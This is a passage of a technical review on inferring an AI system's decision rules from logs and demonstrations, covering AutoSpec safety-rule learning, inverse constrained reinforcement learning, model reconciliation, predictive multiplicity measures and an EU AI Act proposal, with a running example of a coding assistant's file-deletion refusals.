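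These results depend on a fixed vocabulary of 13 predicates, which are statements that can be true or false. Ten of them describe the situation on the ground, but none records whether a controller gave permission. The program therefore cannot learn a rule such as "do not cross without permission", even if pilots follow that rule. If an incident differed from routine traffic only in whether permission was given, the two would look identical to the program, which would discard the pair as inconsistent. The test could not reveal such gaps, because Wang and colleagues confirmed in advance that a handwritten rule set in the same vocabulary could classify every example correctly.

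The third and fourth steps can also remove genuine exceptions. The program gives more weight to reports it has already accepted than to new ones, so the order of the reports can affect the result. It tries other orders only if it has discarded too many pairs. Dropping poorly supported rules makes sense if they reflect errors in the data, but a rule about a rare type of accident would also have little support.

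AutoSpec uses both violations and false alarms to improve rules that experts have already written. Ma and colleagues labelled 291 recorded sessions, 191 from agents that run code and 100 from simulated household robots, as safe or unsafe. AutoSpec applies the current rules to these sessions and collects the mistakes. A solver then identifies predicates that could correct them, and AutoSpec tries four kinds of edit: adding a condition, adding an exception, removing a condition and adding a new rule. It keeps the best edit and repeats until no edit improves the rules or it reaches a limit.

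For example, an initial rule might block every destructive file command. If it caused false alarms about temporary files, the program could add an exception for those files. If the rules then missed deletions made by another method, the program could add a rule for that method.

When the researchers learned rules from 70% of the sessions and tested them on the other 30%, the F1 score was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. In the robot test, one alarm in five was false and the rules missed about one unsafe session in nine. The paper's headline scores are higher, at 0.98 for code and 0.93 for robots. The robot test behind the 0.93 includes all 52 unsafe robot sessions in the data, although the paper describes it as separate from the training data.

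The code test may also have been easier than real use. The researchers had a language model generate the safe sessions and told it to imitate risky tasks while avoiding the predicates that indicate danger, but real users do not reliably avoid those predicates.

This method requires correct labels, but even a correct label does not identify the harmful action, because it covers a whole session. If the unsafe sessions also share a harmless action, the program may build a rule around that action instead.

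The program also needs the right predicates, and it had 16 to 24 for each type of agent. Without a predicate for the user's confirmation, confirmed and unconfirmed deletions would look the same, and the program could not learn "refuse if B and C" from any amount of data. Ma and colleagues point out that mistakes the program cannot resolve show where a new predicate would help. Wrong labels can also cause such mistakes, so someone has to examine them.

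Even with the same data and predicates, the result can depend on the search. On the code data, replacing the solver's suggestions with simple frequency counts reduced the F1 score from 0.98 to 0.20. The program stops when it cannot find a better edit, so it may stop before finding the best rule set.

### Are there enough demonstrations?

An observer who can only collect demonstrations needs to decide when to stop. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to decide, based on the desired confidence that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one and the reward an agent should earn while obeying it.

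The method assumes that some share of people would consider a given route safe. A neural network compares the route with each demonstration and produces something like a count of votes for and against its safety. The program then calculates a cautious estimate, which the true share should reach or exceed with the chosen confidence λ. If there are n votes in favour and none against, the estimate is

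q = (1 − λ)^(1/(n + 1))

At 90% confidence, q is 10% with no votes, 79% with nine votes and 98% with 99. The constraint is therefore very strict when there are few demonstrations, and an agent that obeys it earns little reward. If the agent falls short of the target reward, the observer collects more demonstrations and tries again.

The researchers tested this with a simulated walking robot, using 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations at 80% confidence. The share of runs that violated the true constraint eventually fell below 20% in all three cases, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

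The method was less successful at balancing a pole on a cart, where the reward is higher on the forbidden side. Violations stayed frequent even with 300 demonstrations, although the method did better than the alternative. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee an agent will commit no violations, and that the method assumes the experts make no mistakes and the reward is known.

The confidence level is the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough. The paper treats a violation rate below 20% as confirmation of 80% confidence, but that rate measures something different, the share of an agent's runs that break the true constraint.

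The method's main limitation for identification is that a constraint can be strict enough without being correct. A ban on everything would satisfy any confidence level. The reward target excludes such extreme constraints but may leave several others. If users rarely need to delete files, an assistant that refuses every deletion could meet both targets even if the true constraint covers only unconfirmed deletions. An observer can use the method to establish that there are enough demonstrations to train a useful agent, but not that only one constraint remains.

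### Correcting models that disagree

*Reconciliation* starts with several accurate models and edits their predictions until they largely agree. In 2023, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein introduced an influential version called Reconcile for models that predict probabilities. They argue that a large disagreement between two models always exposes an error in at least one of them.

Researchers can't observe one borrower's true probability of default, but they can count how many borrowers in a group default. Suppose one model's predictions for a group of 100 borrowers average 70%, while another's average 40%. If 45 borrowers default, the first model's predictions are 25 points too high on average. Subtracting 25 points from each of its predictions for this group corrects the average.

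This correction also improves the model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Within the group, the score falls by 0.25², or about 0.06, as long as no prediction drops below zero. The method then searches for another group on which the models disagree and the first model's predictions are all higher or all lower than the second's.

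Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, restate the main theorem. Let ε be the smallest difference that counts as a disagreement and α the smallest share of cases worth correcting. If the models start with Brier scores B₁ and B₂, the number of corrections is at most

16(B₁ + B₂) / (αε²)

At the end, the two models disagree by more than ε on less than a fraction α of the cases, and neither has a worse Brier score than it started with. With enough data, similar guarantees hold for new cases from the same source.

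Behzad and colleagues were the first to test the method in practice, applying it to pairs of similarly accurate models on five data sets, including COMPAS and German Credit. The method needed few corrections to make the models' predictions almost identical. The researchers also extended it to larger collections by reconciling models one after another. If one model in the collection is accurate, the final model will be accurate too, even if others are poor. Similarly, if one model is accurate for a sufficiently large minority group, the others become more accurate for that group.

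Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, developed three related methods:

- *Outlier correction* looks for recorded outcomes that strongly contradict the models' average prediction. It reverses these outcomes in the training data and replaces them with the average prediction in the validation data.
- *Local patching* examines similar validation cases for each new case. If most of a model's errors there are in the same direction, it adjusts the model's prediction.
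- *Pairwise reconciliation* finds the two models that disagree most and corrects the one that does worse where they disagree. It moves that model's predictions towards both the actual outcomes and the original average of all the models.

In pairwise reconciliation, the size of the correction is

z = λ(ȳ − f̄) + (1 − λ)(m̄ − f̄)

Here ȳ is the share of positive outcomes in the group, f̄ is the average prediction of the model being corrected, and m̄ is the average prediction of all the models before any corrections. The weight λ determines how much the outcomes count. In the 100-borrower example, if all the models predicted 60% on average and λ is 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × (−25) + 0.5 × (−10) = −17.5 points. The program accepts a correction only if it improves the Brier score by at least a set amount.

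The researchers tested the methods on collections of 25 accurate models, including logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks. Two models disagreed about a case if their predicted probabilities differed by more than five percentage points. The table gives relative changes from the uncorrected models, with accuracy based on the models' average prediction:

| Data set | Disagreement, pairwise reconciliation | Accuracy, pairwise reconciliation | Disagreement, local patching | Accuracy, local patching | Disagreement, all three | Accuracy, all three |
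|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | −99.7% | +0.3% | −40.0% | −0.5% | −98.8% | +0.3% |
| Rearrest (COMPAS) | −99.8% | −0.7% | −18.9% | −1.8% | −99.0% | −0.7% |
| Moving home | −90.5% | +1.0% | −20.8% | −0.8% | −87.7% | +0.9% |
| Travel time | −96.1% | +2.6% | −21.9% | −4.2% | −95.6% | +2.4% |

Pairwise reconciliation removed almost all the disagreement and improved accuracy on three of the four data sets. Local patching reduced disagreement less and lowered accuracy on all four, possibly because it relied on only five similar cases. But local patching brought the average prediction 6% to 14% closer to the outcomes of similar people, compared with 1% to 5% for pairwise reconciliation.

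Haghighat and colleagues conclude that combinations of the methods offer the best balance, but this depends on how much weight one gives to these local errors. Adding local patching but not outlier correction to pairwise reconciliation made it less accurate on every data set.

### Why agreement does not identify a rule

Reconciliation can correct a disagreement only if there are outcomes to compare with the predictions. "Refuse if B" and "refuse if C" give the same prediction for every command in the assistant's log, so Reconcile would stop without changing either rule, even though they give different predictions for confirmed deletions.

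If the log later included enough confirmed deletions and the assistant had carried them all out, Reconcile could correct the predictions of "refuse if B". But those entries would already have ruled out "refuse if B" as the assistant's rule before any editing, so the evidence would come from them and not from the agreement that followed.

Models can also agree because they share a mistake. Haghighat and colleagues note that pairwise reconciliation cannot correct a bias common to all the models, because a shared bias produces no disagreement. Local patching can correct some shared errors, but only where similar cases have known outcomes.

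Even if the models agreed on every outcome and were correct, this would not establish how the system decides. After reconciliation, each model combines its original rule with many local corrections, so it may not resemble any rule the system could be using. Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one interpretable model to imitate the agreed predictions. This would make those predictions easier to explain, but it would not explain how the system itself reaches decisions.

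Outlier correction can also remove evidence of the constraint being investigated. Suppose the assistant refuses the only three logged commands that would change a backup folder, and none of the candidate rules mentions backups. The candidates would all predict "allow", so outlier correction would treat the three refusals as errors and reverse them, even though they may be the only evidence that the assistant protects backups.

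## What should be reported when several candidates remain?

When several candidate rules remain, an analyst should report which decisions they agree on, which they differ on, and what evidence would distinguish the rules. Measures such as ambiguity can summarize the disagreement, but each leaves out something that a user or an affected person may need to know. They also depend on how thoroughly the analyst searched for good models and how loosely the analyst defined "good".

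### A report on the file-command example

Suppose an analyst has the error-free log of 100 commands but cannot test the coding assistant. A useful report would start with these points:

- The log covers four of the eight kinds of command.
- The candidates are all the rule sets that use features A, B and C without negation.
- The tolerance is zero and there is no penalty for length, so every rule set that matches the whole log counts.
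- The search was complete. It found 56 matching rule sets, which express nine different functions.
- All nine functions refuse unconfirmed deletions and allow confirmed commands that delete nothing, both inside and outside the project.

The report would then list the four kinds of command on which the functions differ:

| Kind of command | Functions that refuse it | Functions that allow it |
|---|---|---|
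| Confirmed deletion outside the project | 6 | 3 |
| Confirmed deletion inside the project | 3 | 6 |
| Unconfirmed command outside the project that deletes nothing | 6 | 3 |
| Unconfirmed command inside the project that deletes nothing | 3 | 6 |

Finally, the report would describe the missing evidence. Submitting one command of each kind on a disposable copy of the files would rule out all but one candidate function.

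The usual alternative is to report one rule and its accuracy, such as "refuse if B, 100% accurate". A user who read this would expect the assistant to refuse every deletion, and might carelessly confirm one, believing nothing would happen. The user could not detect this problem from the accuracy score, because all nine functions are 100% accurate on the log. The longer report shows which decisions are the same under every candidate and which depend on the analyst's choice of rule.

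Even the decisions on which all the candidates agree are certain only if the assistant's real rule is among the candidates. Raising the tolerance to 2% would add a fifth kind of disputed case, unconfirmed deletions inside the project, although the log contains two of these and the assistant refused both.

The counts in the table are not probabilities. Only three of the nine functions refuse a confirmed deletion inside the project, but 32 of the 56 rule sets do, because those three functions can be worded in more ways than the other six combined. A majority vote would therefore give opposite answers depending on whether it counted functions or rule sets.

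### What each measure leaves out

Listing every disputed case is impractical when there are thousands of people and models, so researchers use summary measures:

| Measure | What it describes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | the share of cases that at least one good model would change | how many good models would change each case |
| Discrepancy | the largest share of cases that any single good model would change | the other cases that other good models would change |
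| Viable prediction range | the lowest and highest risk that good models give one person | how many models are near each end |
| Rashomon capacity | how far apart the good models' scores for one case are | whether the scores are high or low |

Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, adapted the first two measures to models that estimate risks. They counted a conflict when a model's estimate differed from the reference model's by at least 20 percentage points. With a tolerance of 1%, they found the following:

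| Prediction task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For almost every patient in the apnea data, some good model would change the estimate by 20 points or more (the ambiguity), but no single good model would do this for more than 1.2% of patients (the discrepancy). A hospital about to replace one model with another may care most about the discrepancy, while a patient has more reason to care about the ambiguity.

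An overall figure can also hide differences between groups. In the rearrest data, ambiguity was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for Black people. Marx and colleagues found a different pattern in data on violent rearrest, where ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

The viable prediction range, which Watson-Daniels and colleagues introduced, can reveal disagreements between models that yes-or-no decisions hide. In their example, two models had almost the same loss and made the same decision in every case, but one put the risk in a particular case at 9.3% and the other at 40%. The range can also mislead, because there may be no good model that predicts a value between its two ends.

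### A small calculation of Rashomon capacity

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, proposed a measure that runs from 1, when all good models give a case the same score, to the number of possible outcomes, when each outcome has a good model that is certain of it. It is defined as

capacity = 2^C, where C = max over w of min over q of Σ w(h) D(h(x), q)

Here h(x) is the prediction of model h for case x, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with base-2 logarithms. The inner step finds the compromise prediction q that is closest to the models' predictions on average. The outer step chooses the weights w that maximize this average distance.

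Suppose two models estimate the chance that the coding assistant will refuse a confirmed deletion, one at 90% and the other at 10%. By symmetry, the weights are equal and the compromise is 50%. Both models are then at the same distance from it:

C = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53

The capacity is 2^0.53, or about 1.44. The same method gives these results for other pairs of scores:

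| Scores of the two models | Decisions with a 50% cutoff | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 49% and 51% | conflict | 1.00 |
| 40% and 60% | conflict | 1.02 |
| 9.3% and 40% | agree | 1.07 |
| 10% and 90% | conflict | 1.44 |
| 0% and 100% | conflict | 2.00 |

The models in the first row almost agree but lead to conflicting decisions, while those in the third row lead to the same decision even though one risk is four times the other. Capacity ranks these cases sensibly, but few readers would guess that 1.07 on a scale from 1 to 2 represents a fourfold difference in risk. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that capacity can look small even when scores vary significantly, and they recommend measuring conflicts in both scores and decisions.

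For any one case, a few models provably give the same capacity as the whole Rashomon set, and the number needed is at most the number of possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, the models with the lowest and highest scores are enough. Describing a whole data set takes more models, but on COMPAS, 10 well-chosen neural networks captured most of the variation among 163.

### A proposal for the EU AI Act

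Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that disagreement among good models could help companies meet their legal duties in the European Union. The argument, which is their own interpretation of the Act, has three steps:

1. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. The European Commission has told the bodies that write the technical standards to interpret accuracy broadly, as the ability to perform the intended task.
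2. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation that covers accuracy for "specific persons". Article 13 requires similar information for deployers, the organizations that use the system, "when appropriate".
3. If equally accurate models disagree about a person, none of them can make a reliable prediction for that person. The amount of disagreement is therefore a measure of individual performance.

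The second step is weaker than it looks because the paper's quotations omit some words. The Act as adopted in 2024 refers to "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that accuracy figures for each group are enough. The third step reasonably treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability, but models that agree about someone can still be wrong in the same way.

Frohnapfel and colleagues present their approach as one possible way to comply. They recommend two measures. The *conflict ratio* is the share of good models on the losing side of a vote about one person:

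conflict ratio = min(models that predict yes, models that predict no) / all good models

The conflict ratio ranges from 0 to 50%. In the file-command example, it is 33% for each of the four disputed kinds of command if each function has one vote. The second measure, *δ-ambiguity*, is the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level δ. At δ = 0, it equals ordinary ambiguity.

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that the provider give deployers a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for every affected person, and that a human take part in decisions with a high ratio. They acknowledge that involving a human in these decisions goes beyond what the Act requires of deployers.

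These provisions do not apply yet. The paper gives the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU has since postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), and August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only bought time.

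### How the search and the tolerance affect the figures

For complex model classes, Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend training a few hundred models and keeping the accurate ones. They tested this on US survey data, using 253 decision trees with varied settings in each test to predict who has a job. The trees showed the least disagreement when they were all trained on the same 7,000 records. When each tree was trained on its own random sample of those records, drawn with replacement, they showed about as much disagreement as trees trained on entirely new records.

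The researchers also compared this simpler approach with TreeFARMS, which finds every good sparse tree. On COMPAS, ambiguity was 48.0% with 500 trees from the simpler approach and 52.0% with the more than two million trees from TreeFARMS. A small but varied collection can therefore identify most of the disputed cases. The conflict ratios were less consistent, as the simpler approach overstated the number of people with high ratios on two data sets and tended to understate it on a third, compared with TreeFARMS.

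A less varied collection of models can miss most of the disagreement. Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 linear models on COMPAS, varying only the penalties that keep the models simple. Their ambiguity was 10% and their discrepancy 7%, far below the earlier figures of 44% and 17% from an exact search. Any disagreement an incomplete search finds is real, but the models it missed may disagree on other cases.

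A loose tolerance has the opposite effect. In the employment test, the best tree was 77.6% accurate and the tolerance was ten percentage points, so a tree with 67.6% accuracy still qualified. A constant guess would be 53.1% accurate, so a tree at that limit lost about 40% of the best tree's improvement over guessing. Some of the reported conflicts may therefore have come from trees that nobody would deploy. In further tests with other types of model and a tolerance of two points, varying the data also revealed more disagreement.

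In the COMPAS test by Marx and colleagues, one competing model was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the reference model on about 1,076 test cases and disagreed with it on 15.1% of them. The standard error of such a difference is about 1.2 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A tolerance of 1% is therefore not too loose here. Marx and colleagues calculate both measures for every possible tolerance, so readers can see how much the results depend on the tolerance chosen.

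A report should also state which choices the analyst did not vary. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh and colleagues point out that most definitions of multiplicity fix one class of models or one processed data set. Such definitions overlook decisions about collecting and cleaning data, which can also change the final model.

### Disagreement in automated machine learning

Automated machine-learning packages train many models and normally return only the best one, so users may never learn about good alternatives. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that reports the alternatives, and uses it to compare two packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. Each package had two hours for each of four splits of the data. The comparison used six performance measures and seven tolerances, from 1% to 25% of the best score.

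The AutoGluon and H2O packages performed almost equally well on one standard measure of ranking quality, averaging 0.856 and 0.852 respectively. A larger share of AutoGluon's models counted as good, but their predictions were similar to one another. H2O's good models had higher ambiguity and discrepancy at every tolerance, and wider prediction ranges.

The researchers also measured how easily someone could choose a model for its explanation:

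hackability = 1 − (largest share of good models that rank the same feature in their top k)

A score of 0.6 means that even the most widely shared feature is in the top k for only 40% of good models. With a small tolerance, the score was close to zero for AutoGluon on most data sets and clearly higher for H2O. A score of zero guarantees agreement on only one feature, so it does not rule out this kind of manipulation, although Woźnica and colleagues interpret it that way. If every good model ranked age highly but only some ranked race highly, the score would be zero, and a company could still pick a model that appeared to ignore race.

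Memory problems forced the researchers to limit H2O to 20 models, which makes the comparison of set sizes unreliable. The limit is less likely to explain H2O's higher ambiguity, because adding good models to a set can only raise ambiguity. The comparison of explanations is weaker because the researchers did not calculate feature importance the same way for all models. They acknowledge both problems.

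### What affected people want

*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analyses 358 responses to a survey of US adults. Each participant read about one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits or choosing passengers for seat upgrades. Participants rated the system's fairness, then rated it again after learning that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but sometimes disagreed with the first.

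The average rating did not change significantly. On a scale from −3 to 3, agreement that the system would make good or fair decisions fell by 0.12 points, while agreement that using it was appropriate rose by 0.13 points.

Participants had much stronger opinions about what to do when the models disagree. They repeatedly chose between two randomly selected options. They picked a decision by a human expert 79.5% of the time it was offered, more than any other option, and a random decision only 27.9% of the time. They also tended to reject using the original model. Their preference for a human expert was stronger when the stakes were high.

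These results support human review of disputed cases, but not the random choice among good models that Black and colleagues suggest as one option. The survey described hypothetical situations, and participants did not know whether the models disagreed about them personally. Meyer and colleagues expect that people who knew this would judge the system less fair.

Someone who has been refused a loan needs to know whether an equally accurate model would have approved it, how far apart the lowest and highest risk estimates are, and who can review the decision. A list of 500 models would not help them. Providing this information and review may be hard on a large scale. With an ambiguity of 52%, as in the COMPAS trees, a human would have to review more than half of all cases.

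Meyer and colleagues suggest reducing the disagreement with a more complex model, such as a combination of several models, and then sending only the remaining disputed cases to a human. But they warn that combining models can hide the original disagreement, which makes a decision harder to challenge. A developer who combines models should therefore keep the separate predictions and disclose them to the people concerned.
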